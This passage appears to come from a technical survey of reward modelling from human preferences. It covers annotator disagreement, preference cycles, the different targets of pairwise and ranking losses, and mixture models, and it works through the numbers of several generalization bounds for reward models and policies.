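
Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this formally in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. They code an answer as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for no preference, and assume that a person with no preference who is forced to choose picks A or B with equal probability. Let μ be the average answer, τ the variance across people of each person's average answer, and α the probability of no preference. Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. If 70% of forced choices favour A, then μ = 0.4, but α can be anything up to 0.6 and τ anything up to 0.84 − α.

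Developers can estimate τ by asking the same people again, because the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person self-contradicts is exactly τ/2. They can estimate α by letting people abstain. Suppose a developer wants to know, with 95% confidence, whether τ and α for a single comparison are above certain thresholds, and each is at least 0.1 away from its threshold. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove then requires about 960 answers with the option to abstain, 15,300 repeated answers and 61,300 ordinary ones. Averages over a dataset require far fewer answers per comparison. Two thousand repeated comparisons would estimate the overall rate of self-contradiction to within about two percentage points.

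The method assumes that a person's two answers to the same question are independent, given that person's tastes. Someone who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it, which makes noise look like a stable preference, so some time should pass before the question is repeated.

### How often annotators agree

Most published agreement rates compare different people's judgments. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, experts compared chatbots' answers and could call a tie. Two experts agreed on 63% of first-turn votes when a tie counted as a third option, and on 81% when only clear preferences counted. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore involved ties, which a forced choice would have hidden.

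InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, slightly less than the 77.3% agreement within a separate group who supplied no training data. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. That figure compares two groups, so it reflects both noise and any difference in their standards.

An agreement rate also puts a loose limit on how accurate a reward model can be. If 72.6% is the average agreement and every pair is equally contentious, then 84% of people hold the majority view on each pair, and a perfect reward model would match a random annotator 84% of the time. But the average would be the same if people were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, and then no model could do better than 72.6%. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate whether InstructGPT's reward model,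 which was 72.4% accurate on familiar annotators, was almost perfect or missed the majority view on many pairs.

### A cycle that no reward can fit

Suppose that annotators fall into three equally large groups, with the rankings A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. Each annotator is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The odds around this loop multiply to 8, but under Bradley–Terry they would have to multiply to 1.

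The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score. At the minimum of the pair loss, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its observed number. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so equal scores meet this condition. Because the loss is convex, no other scores do, except those that add the same constant to all three. By symmetry, equal scores also minimize the Plackett–Luce loss.

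The generalization bound still holds when annotators disagree or contradict themselves, because it requires no assumption about how they produce the labels. With 30,000 lists, the linear model's loss is within 0.08 of the best-fitting reward's loss, and with a hundred times as many, within 0.008.

The claim that the best-fitting reward is the annotators' own fails here. That reward has a pair loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, while a model that gave the correct two-to-one odds for each pair would reach 0.637. For whole rankings, its loss is log 6 ≈ 1.79 against an attainable log 3 ≈ 1.10, since only three of the six orders ever occur. More data closes the gap between training loss and population risk, but it does not help the reward model represent the cycle.

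In a finite sample, the fitted scores will differ slightly by chance, so a policy that always picks the top-scoring response might choose A after one round of data collection and B after the next. Any strict order of the three responses matches at most 56% of the individual judgements, while a model that could represent the cycle would match 67%.

A developer with one ranking per prompt can't directly detect cyclic preferences, because each ranking is consistent on its own. To detect them, the developer needs several people to rank the same responses, or prompts with shared features across which the same cycle appears repeatedly.

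Pukdee and colleagues simulated a milder failure. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted scores relative to the best-fitting ones fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did without the alteration. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 without the alteration.

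They also suggest a reason to suspect a dataset in which someone made each preferred response by editing the rejected one. Bradley–Terry holds if the preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, and editing makes them dependent. But Bradley–Terry can also hold when the responses are dependent. For example, if a developer draws two responses at random and an annotator chooses between them exactly as Bradley–Terry prescribes, the winner and loser are generally dependent. A failed independence test is therefore weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, and multiplying the odds around loops is a more direct check where the data allow it.

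### Two likelihoods, two answers

Statisticians have a standard theory of maximum likelihood under misspecification. Let θ° be the parameters of the best-fitting reward, H the average second-derivative matrix of a list's loss at θ°, and V the covariance matrix of the loss gradient there. With a fixed number of parameters and many independent lists, the estimate θ̂ is approximately normal around θ°, with covariance

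H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / N.

This is the sandwich variance. V measures how much the gradient varies from list to list, and H measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. If the Plackett–Luce model is true and the developer uses the full likelihood, then V = H and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹/N.

The all-pairs loss requires the sandwich variance estimate even when the Plackett–Luce model is correct, because the loss treats overlapping comparisons as independent. With six equally good responses, the fifteen pairs carry only as much information as 6.4 independent comparisons, so H⁻¹/N understates the variance by a factor of 2.3. When each annotator ranks many lists, V must also be computed from gradients summed by annotator to account for the dependence between those lists.

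Standard errors can be correct even when the target is wrong. In the cycle example, V happens to equal H for the full likelihood, so the ordinary standard errors are correct and comparing the two matrices would not reveal a problem. But those standard errors describe uncertainty about equal scores, which don't represent any annotator's preferences.

The full likelihood and the all-pairs loss can also have different targets. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three summaries long, medium, short, and the other 45% rank them short, medium, long. In the limit of unlimited data, the fitted weights are as follows, with the medium summary's weight set to 1.

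| Loss | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.14 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Full ranking | 0.84 | 1 | 0.60 |

The all-pairs fit ranks the long summary first, while the full likelihood ranks the medium one first, even though no annotator did. The two methods rank different summaries first whenever the larger group makes up between 50% and 60% of annotators.

This happens because the Plackett–Luce likelihood treats a ranking as a series of choices. If all scores were equal, the medium summary would be expected to win a third of the first choices and half of the second choices, or 0.83 choices per ranking. It actually wins one choice in every ranking, always the second, so the fit raises its score. In the pair data, it wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the fit does not raise its score.

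How efficient the two estimates are when the model is true therefore doesn't help a developer choose between them here. Collecting more rankings will make the developer more certain that the long summary is best if they use one loss, and that the medium summary is best if they use the other.

### What pooled comparisons recover

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives a simple interpretation of the all-pairs fit. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received.

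Define a response's Borda count as its average probability of beating the other responses, taken over all annotators. If all pairs are equally common, the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, then the fitted scores put the responses in the order of their Borda counts. The argument is the one from the cycle example. At the minimum,

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

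for every response a. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with more wins must have a higher score. The name comes from an old voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it.

Borda counts don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs that information. The reward model learns to favor responses that leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data, because populations with very different strengths of preference can give the same answers. Borda counts and average utilities do rank responses the same way in some cases, for example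 when hidden context adds independent noise from the same well-behaved distribution to the utility of every response.

Like voters, annotators whose rankings are combined by Borda count can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

Borda counts also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses. The first type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the fit ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, that order reverses, even though the annotators' preferences are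 the same. If a single Bradley–Terry reward described all the annotators' preferences, the sampling would affect only the precision of the estimate.

To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated political groups' rewards from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda order, and for 136 it could alter the top choice. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the probability from some options to others was enough to change the order. The same mechanism applies to chatbot responses, but the percentages may differ because these were survey options with inferred rewards.

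They argue that a developer should instead aim for the average reward over annotator types. In their example, one type gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, a second gives 0, 1 and 4, and a third gives 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for the other two, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them and comes first in the Borda order.

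It is debatable whether the average reward is the better target. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward difference of 4 means only that a person picks the same summary 98% of the time. Averaging rewards therefore gives more weight to people who answer consistently, and someone may be consistent about a trivial matter but waver over an important one. Shirali's team accepts that choosing the target is a social and policy question, but they prove that, under weak conditions, only averages of this kind (possibly with unequal weights) give an order that the preference data determine.

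### Why three responses can reveal what two cannot

Having annotators choose among three responses instead of two recovers some of the lost information. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) start with a population in which half the annotators have linear reward weights β and the other half have −β. The annotators split evenly on every pair, whatever β is, so one comparison per person can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone is indifferent.

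In another example with three summaries, half the population gives the long, medium and short ones Plackett–Luce weights of 4, 1 and 1/4, and the other half gives them 1/4, 1 and 4. The population splits evenly on every pair. But when people pick their favourite of the three, the long and short summaries each get about 40% of the votes and the medium one gets about 19%. If everyone were indifferent, each would get a third.

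Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an econometrics theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. Under this theorem, the choice probabilities determine the whole distribution of people's tastes if each person chooses once from at least three options, rewards are linear, and tastes are independent of the options people see. The theorem also requires that the options' features vary freely in a region around zero and that extreme tastes are not too common.

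The theorem assumes the choice probabilities are known exactly, so it gives no sample size. In the example with weights of 4, 1 and 1/4, each answer provides an average of 0.051 nats of evidence against the hypothesis that everyone is indifferent, and a hundred answers would usually be convincing. With weights of 1.5, 1 and 2/3, the evidence per answer is 72 times smaller. When tastes are weak, the evidence falls with the fourth power of their strength, so halving β multiplies the number of answers needed by about sixteen. Recovering an unknown distribution over a thousand features would be far harder than telling these two hypotheses apart.

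Full rankings of six responses contain these three-way choices, but the ordinary all-pairs loss can't use them because it depends only on how many times each response beat each other response. In the example, those counts are the same as for coin flips. To detect the two groups, a method has to keep each annotator's comparisons together and check which combinations of answers occur.

An annotator who makes many comparisons can also be identified from pairs alone. Chidambaram and colleagues note that each person must make at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as the reward has parameters. Even then, their exact solution requires the person's choice probabilities, but a real annotator supplies only individual choices.

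### Mixtures of annotator types

A mixture model assumes that each annotator belongs to one of a few unobserved types, each with its own reward function. Developers usually fit one with expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current reward functions and all of an annotator's answers to calculate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. The second refits each type's reward function, weighting each annotator's answers by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. The result can depend on the starting point because the likelihood can have several local maxima.

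Chidambaram and colleagues built a version for direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They tested it on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and asked each user a single question. The policies for the opposite personalities reached accuracies of 52% and 55% when users chose between two phrases, and 58% each when users chose among three. Training on a large dataset with the true personality labels gave 76% and 77%, so adding a third phrase closed only a small part of the gap.

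Their other test simulated users from four countries, each answering 32 survey questions in pairs. Accuracy across countries ranged from 71% to 77% for the mixture and from 68% to 75% for a single ordinary policy used for everyone. The mixture did better for Britain and Pakistan but worse for Indonesia and Mexico, with an average gain of about half a percentage point. Separate models therefore seem worthwhile mainly when groups have strongly opposed tastes.

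Separating annotators into types leaves less data for each type. In the running example with 1,000 features, the large-sample error in predicted score differences was 0.137 with the full likelihood. If annotators split into four equal groups, the error for each group doubles to 0.27, even when the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. For a group that makes up 5% of annotators, the error rises to 0.61. With 40 annotators in total, there is also a 13% chance that none of them belongs to such a group.

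The generalization bound also gets worse. The mixture likelihood multiplies together all of an annotator's answers before averaging over types, so each training example is an annotator rather than a list, and the running example has only 40 annotators.

If a developer wants one policy for everyone, the fitted types still have to be combined. Suppose the types are known and a member of every type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the average reward can then be estimated directly from the pairs on which all the types agree. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities gives

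P(all prefer y) / P(all prefer y′) = exp(sum over types of the reward difference),

so the unanimous pairs follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is the number of types times the average reward.

This estimate is consistent, but it discards every disputed pair. In their summary example, the three types would all agree on long versus short less than 2% of the time. With ten nearly indifferent types, only one pair in 512 would be unanimous. They prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss applied directly to a single policy must discard the disputed pairs. The result extends to a single reward model trained in the same way, because the proof depends on the policy only through the reward it implies. The chance of a particular split depends on each type's reward difference, and a model of the average doesn't contain those differences.

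In an experiment with simulated preferences for long, short and mid-length text, the unanimous-only loss raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the experimenters resampled the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison measures the benefit of consistent labels but not the effect of discarding data. Fitting one reward model per type and averaging their scores avoids discarding data, though each model again trains only on its own type's labels.

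A less demanding correction needs only two answers from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use these pairs to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then adjust the predicted preference probabilities for this variance. The adjustment is approximate, so some bias remains, and the developer has to train a second model to estimate how often the two answers match.

### Parameters for each annotator

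One can also fit a separate reward function for each annotator. In the running example, each function would have 1,000 parameters fitted to 750 rankings, and the error would rise from 0.137 to about 0.87. We also could not tell from the 40 fitted functions what a new user wants.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep a single reward and let only its scale vary. In their model, an annotator with characteristics x prefers y to y′ with probability

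σ(s(x)(r(y) − r(y′))),

where s(x) is larger for people who judge more reliably. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% preference when s = 1 and an 88% preference when s = 2. A negative scale describes someone who tends to choose the worse response.

Scaling a shared reward by s adds only the parameters of s, far fewer than a separate reward for each annotator would need. It suits annotators who differ in care or expertise. It can't describe two annotators who agree about accuracy but differ on whether they prefer brevity or detail, because everyone with a positive scale ranks responses in the same order.

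The model has other drawbacks. Doubling the reward and halving the scale leaves every probability unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix part of the scale function in advance. The likelihood is convex in the reward parameters alone and in the scale parameters alone, but generally not in both together. Their algorithm alternates gradient steps between the two sets, and the proof that it converges to the true parameters assumes that it starts close to them and that the two sets interact only to a limited extent.

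Inattentive annotators are a problem even for this model. Suppose that careful people prefer A to B and B to C with odds of nine to one each, so that Bradley–Terry gives A odds of 81 to one over C. If half of all answers are coin flips, annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 74% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities imply 84% for A over C. The order is still correct, but the largest differences look too small. Fitting a separate scale for each annotator helps if the same people are always inattentive, but not if everyone is inattentive half the time.

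When annotators have to choose between equally good responses, a similar remedy is to let them report ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. Forced choices mostly add noise if annotators break ties at random, but if they favour the longer response or the one shown first, the reward model can learn that habit as a preference, and extra data will only reinforce it.

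### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

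The wider distributions also helped in choosing between responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Judging responses by the low end of their score distributions reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

The method can flag contentious responses without annotator identities and with little extra computation. But anonymous comparisons can't separate noise from stable disagreement, so a wide distribution could mean either. The model also draws the scores of the two responses independently, even though someone who likes one long response will probably like another.

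### Models of preference without a reward

None of these models gives a group of identical annotators cyclic preferences. A general preference model can, because it doesn't use scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) defines a preference model as any function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. In the cycle example, such a function could reach the attainable loss of 0.637.

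The number of parameters depends on how the developer restricts the function. One simple choice sets the log-odds of y over y′ to φ(y)ᵀAφ(y′), where φ gives the features of a response and A is an antisymmetric matrix, so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. With 1,000 features, this model has 499,500 parameters instead of 1,000, and the running example has only 450,000 pairs.

As with linear rewards, the bound can use a limit on the size of A instead of the parameter count. If the features have length at most 1 and the Frobenius norm of A is at most 2, the Rademacher complexity is at most 2/√n. This is the same as for a linear reward with scores between −1 and 1, so the bound is again 0.08. But the limit restricts which preferences the model can express. A cycle of three responses with perpendicular features, each preferred to the next at two-to-one odds, requires a norm of 1.7.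 Ten unrelated cycles of this kind require 5.4, and the complexity bound grows in proportion to the norm.

Without scores, there may be no best response to train a policy toward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual substitute, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other policy.

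In the symmetric cycle, the Nash policy picks A, B and C equally often. If 40% of annotators instead rank A≻B≻C, 20% rank B≻C≻A and 40% rank C≻A≻B, then A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The all-pairs reward puts A first because A has the most wins overall, even though most annotators prefer C to A. The Nash policy picks C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. No alternative beats it on average, but it picks B one time in five, even though 80% of annotators consider B worse than A.

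## Bounds for neural-network reward models

The informative bounds so far apply to a linear head on a frozen language model, but OpenAI trained all 6 billion weights of InstructGPT's reward model.

The theorem of Ackermann and colleagues formally covers networks, since it requires only a bounded loss, but its Rademacher term can be too large for the bound to be useful. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and a network can match any pattern of signs on the training pairs, the complexity of the score differences is 2. The term is then 4 × 2 = 8, although no single loss can exceed 2.13. Limiting the norms of the layers reduces the complexity, but the usual bounds multiply these norms. If each of 32 layers can double the length of a vector, the product is about 4.3 billion, and dividing by √30,000 still leaves about 25 million. As Ackermann and colleagues note, the term tends to zero for models with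 bounded norms as the data grow, but that does not guarantee that it is small at 30,000 prompts.

### Smooth rewards in many dimensions

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume instead that the true reward is smooth. They start by splitting the excess loss of the fitted network r̂ into two parts:

L(r̂) − L(r\*) ≤ 2 sup_r |L(r) − L_N(r)| + (L(r°) − L(r\*)),

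where r\* is the true reward, r° is the best-fitting one and L_N is the average training loss. The term with sup_r is the stochastic error, which comes from having a finite sample. The term in brackets is the approximation error, which remains however much data the developer collects. A larger network has a larger stochastic error and a smaller approximation error, so Luo and colleagues choose the depth at which both shrink at the same rate. Up to a constant and a smaller term for the chance of an unlucky sample, the mean squared error in the scores is then at most

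d^(⌊β⌋+1) (log N)² N^(−β/(d+2β)).

Here N is the number of comparisons, d is the dimension of the network's input, and β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the true reward.

The dimension d appears in the exponent because a smooth function can vary independently in distant regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with d. Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters represent a text by 4,096 numbers. With d = 4,096, β = 2 and a million comparisons, N^(−β/(d+2β)) is about 0.99. Halving this value would take about 10^617 times as many comparisons. Reducing it to 0.1 with a million comparisons would require a reward with about 1,000 bounded derivatives, and the factor multiplying the rate would then contain 4,096 to the power of 1,025.

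Text might have far fewer effective dimensions than 4,096. Luo and colleagues cite Jiao's team (2023) and Havrilla and Liao (2024), who relate a network's error to the intrinsic dimension of its inputs, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface they lie on. If 20 could replace 4,096 in the exponent, the rate at a million comparisons would be 0.32, and with 50 it would be 0.60. But Luo and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes prompts have a density over the whole d-dimensional space, which excludes data on a lower-dimensional surface. They also don't measure the intrinsic dimension of any text. Even if 20 replaced 4,096 everywhere in the formula, the factor in front would bring the bound to tens of millions.

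The bound from Luo and colleagues also fits language models poorly because it assumes a fixed set of possible responses, the same for every prompt. The bound grows with the square root of the size of this set and requires enough comparisons to connect all the responses in it. A language model can produce an astronomical number of texts, and annotators see only a few of them for each prompt.

Their experiments tested the tradeoff between the two errors. They simulated prompts with ten coordinates and two possible responses, then trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each design 50 times. As the networks grew, the regret fell and then rose, and a broad range of intermediate sizes did almost equally well. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern.

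The experiments agree with the theory only in direction. With β = 2, the theorem requires a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep for this problem, while the largest network tested had 4,096 units per layer and 13 layers. Leaving out its unspecified constant, the bound on the squared error is about 2.7 million, even though true rewards lie between −2 and 2. The simulated reward was also easier to learn than a general function of ten variables, because it depended on a single weighted sum of the transformed coordinates. The networks may have done well by finding that sum, which the bound doesn't account for.

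### When the best response is clear

A policy can pick the right response even when the scores are somewhat wrong, provided the best response is well ahead of the others. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For every alternative response and every t between 0 and 1/2, they require that

P(the best response beats the alternative with probability at most 1/2 + t) ≤ c t^(α/(1−α)),

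where the outer probability is over prompts. A larger α, which lies between 0 and 1, means fewer near-ties. For example, if there are two responses and the better one's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the condition holds with α = 1/2 and c = 2. The chance is then below 55% for a tenth of the prompts.

Let ε² be the mean squared error in the scores, summed over the possible responses. Luo and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy that picks the top-scoring response is at most a constant times

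(ε²)^(1/(3−2α)).

The proof divides prompts by whether the best response leads by more than a threshold η. When the lead is smaller, choosing the runner-up adds little regret, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. When the lead is larger, a wrong choice requires a total score error of at least η, and a small mean squared error limits the share of prompts where this can happen. Choosing η to balance the two contributions gives the exponent in the regret bound. If the squared error falls by a factor of 100, the bound falls by a factor of 4.6 without the margin condition, 10 with α = 1/2, and nearly 100 as α approaches 1.

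This theorem can be strengthened. If the policy picks the wrong response, the reward it loses is at most the error in that response's score plus the error in the best one's. The regret is therefore at most √2 ε, even without a margin condition. This bound has an exponent of 1/2 on ε², which is better than the 1/3 that Luo and colleagues obtain without the condition and equal to what they obtain with α = 1/2. Using the same observation in their proof improves the exponent under the margin condition to 1/(2 − α), which is 2/3 when α = 1/2. Clear preferences therefore improve the bound, but part of the improvement in the original theorem arises because its bound without the condition is loose.

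Luo and colleagues ran a second experiment to show the value of clear preferences. They replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons. Regret rose and became more variable as this share increased. But the true rewards, and therefore the leads that the theorem relies on, did not change. The experiment shows that noisier labels make the estimated scores worse, which would be true without any margin condition.

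### Which responses a network treats as similar

A smoothness assumption leaves out what a pre-trained network already represents about which responses are alike. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to include this in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*. They fix one prompt and draw a graph whose nodes are all the possible responses. Each comparison in the dataset adds an edge. Pre-training also adds an edge between two responses whenever their rewards are strongly related across the reward functions that fine-tuning could produce. One can then estimate how much better one response is than another by following a path between them, with uncertainty adding up along the way. They treat the trained reward model as if it made these estimates optimally.

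The uncertainty depends on how easily the responses fall into clusters. Suppose that dividing them into M clusters makes the average uncertainty within a cluster fall as M^(−α), and that the paths created by pre-training remain fairly uncertain. Then the overall uncertainty after n comparisons falls roughly as n^(−α), up to logarithmic factors, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in this rate. Here α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the margin condition.

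They use the theory to compare having the language model write each response independently with having it write a tree, in which responses share an opening and then branch. In the case above, the tree reduces the uncertainty by an extra factor of (log n)^(1−α)/log log n. With 20,000 comparisons, about the number in their experiments, and ignoring the unknown constants, this factor is 1.4 for α = 0.5 and 0.5 for α = 0.9, so the predicted advantage is small and can reverse. When pre-training leaves very little uncertainty along its paths, the theory predicts that independent responses work better.

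The experiments showed a clearer advantage for the tree data. Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of data for conversation, mathematics and dialogue summaries, then trained a policy on each reward model. GPT-4 preferred the policy from the tree data in 74%, 63% and 58% of comparisons, respectively. GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. For the tree data, it received the shared opening as context and judged only what followed. Easier judgements could therefore explain the result just as well as the graph's structure.

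The analysis can't yet provide a guarantee for a particular reward model because Qiu and colleagues don't measure the edges that pre-training creates, their assumption of optimal inference is an analogy rather than a theorem about training, and they fix the prompt, so the analysis doesn't cover how the model does on new prompts.

### Counting functions and parameters

A computer can store only finitely many networks, which suggests counting them. *Beyond RLHF* studies language models whose own probabilities determine which response people prefer. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) shows that, if the class Π of candidate models is finite and contains the true one, the divergence between the true model and the fitted one is at most of order

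log(|Π|/δ)/n,

multiplied by a factor for how well the training responses cover those of the true model. The rate is 1/n, not the usual 1/√n, because a model that is nearly right has almost the same loss as the true model on every pair. Chance therefore has less room to favour it.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a similar inequality for models that predict preferences without scoring each response. A class of such models can include the true preference probabilities even when preferences are cyclic. The mean squared error in the predicted probabilities on new pairs is at most 2/n times the sum of log(|P|/δ) and the total squared error on the training pairs, where |P| is the number of models in the class.

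Taking the logarithm makes enormous classes manageable, but not the class of all large networks. A network with 6 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(96 billion) possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 67 billion. Divided by 30,000, it is 2.2 million. Even for a linear head with 4,096 weights, the same calculation gives 1.5, which makes the bound on the squared error in the probabilities 3, although that error can't exceed 1. The norm-based bounds for linear heads are much tighter because they reflect how little most small changes to the weights affect the scores, which a count of settings leaves out.

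Another approach is to bound the error in the network's parameters. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this error falls as √(p/n) for a smooth network with p parameters, if the network class contains the true reward and n is large enough. This improves on the nonlinear bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which doesn't go to zero even with unlimited data.

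The theorem requires the comparisons to contain information about every direction in parameter space. Formally, for each pair one takes the gradient of the score difference with respect to the parameters, and the average outer product of these gradients must have no zero eigenvalue. This is impossible when parameters outnumber comparisons, as they did for InstructGPT's reward model. In a standard transformer, the condition fails however many comparisons there are. An attention layer multiplies two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, so doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys changes no score, and the comparisons can't be used to tell which setting is the true one.

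The condition can still guide data collection for small models. Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter reward model for a simulated running robot on 100 comparisons, and it ordered 73% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 trajectories collected at random raised accuracy to 77%, while adding 50 selected to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The finite-class bound treats every function alike. The PAC-Bayes bounds introduced earlier instead let the developer favour some functions in the distribution P, before using the data to choose Q. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) gives the inequality for reward models. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q,

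average true loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))),

where both averages are over reward models drawn from Q.

The proof starts with P, which doesn't depend on the data. Functions drawn from P therefore don't tend to fit accidents of the sample, and large gaps between their true and training losses are exponentially rare. To move from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that the average of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Applying this to 2(n − 1) times the squared gap gives the bound. With the numbers used earlier for the version of Ralaivola and colleagues (a training error of 25%, a divergence of 300 and 30,000 examples), this form limits the true error to 32.2%, slightly worse than their 31.6%.

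A large network can have a small divergence if training barely changes its weights. Suppose P adds random Gaussian noise to each pre-trained weight, and Q adds noise of the same size to each trained weight. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by twice the noise variance. For 6 billion weights, a divergence of 300 requires the noise vector to be about 3,200 times as long as the change in the weights from training. The reward model would have to stay accurate with that much noise added.

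*VRM* gives a PAC-Bayes bound for a model that passes each response through unobserved intermediate variables before scoring it. The paper argues that an ordinary reward model, which lacks these variables, has a looser bound because its divergence is fixed and training can't reduce it. This is weak evidence for the new design, because one can also choose Q for an ordinary network, as in the Gaussian example, and a looser bound on a model's error doesn't mean that the error is larger.

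### Compressing what training changed

The most successful PAC-Bayes bounds for language models put all of Q's probability on one compressed model. Suppose a file of C bits is enough to reconstruct the trained model from the pre-trained one. If P gives that file a probability of about 2^(−C), the divergence is about C log 2. The pre-trained model's weights don't add to the divergence, however many there are, because the developer fixed them before seeing the data.

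Lotfi and colleagues used this method in 2023 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for language-model pre-training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended it to policies trained on tasks where a program can check the answer. Such a policy samples its answers, which adds a second source of randomness. To handle this, they draw random noise for each possible next word in advance and choose the word with the highest sum of noise and log-probability. Given the noise, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, so ordinary inequalities apply.

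The teacher was a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B trained by reinforcement learning. A student with the same pre-trained weights then wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's word probabilities. Training could adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the student's network, or 3,984 in total. Rounding each number to one of five values and compressing the result gave a file of less than a kilobyte. The teacher can be any size, because the bound depends only on the final file.

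For mathematics, the file was 7,726 bits long and there were 456,285 training problems. At 95% confidence, the student's accuracy on new problems is at most about 10.9 percentage points below its measured accuracy. Of these points, 7.7 account for the limited number of training problems, 1.0 for the randomness of 64 answers per problem, and 2.2 for measuring accuracy on a subsample of 4,096 problems. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training a standard adapter for the same model, with many more parameters, gave vacuous bounds.

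The bound requires the pre-trained model to be independent of the training problems, but most of these came from public datasets that a model released in 2026 may already have been trained on. A developer who collects new human rankings after choosing the pre-trained model avoids this dependence.

Nobody appears to have published a numerical bound of this kind for a reward model trained on human rankings. Such a bound would be easier to obtain in one respect, because a reward model gives a response the same score every time, so the bound needs no allowance for random answers. The difficulty is the number of rankings. The table applies the compression bound, at 95% confidence, to the share of misordered pairs in each list.

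| What the file describes | Bits | Penalty with 30,000 lists | Lists for a penalty of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion weights, 16 bits each | 96 billion | vacuous | 13 trillion |
| Linear head, 4,096 weights, 16 bits each | 65,536 | 87 points | 9.1 million |
| Update as large as the mathematics student's | 7,726 | 30 points | 1.1 million |
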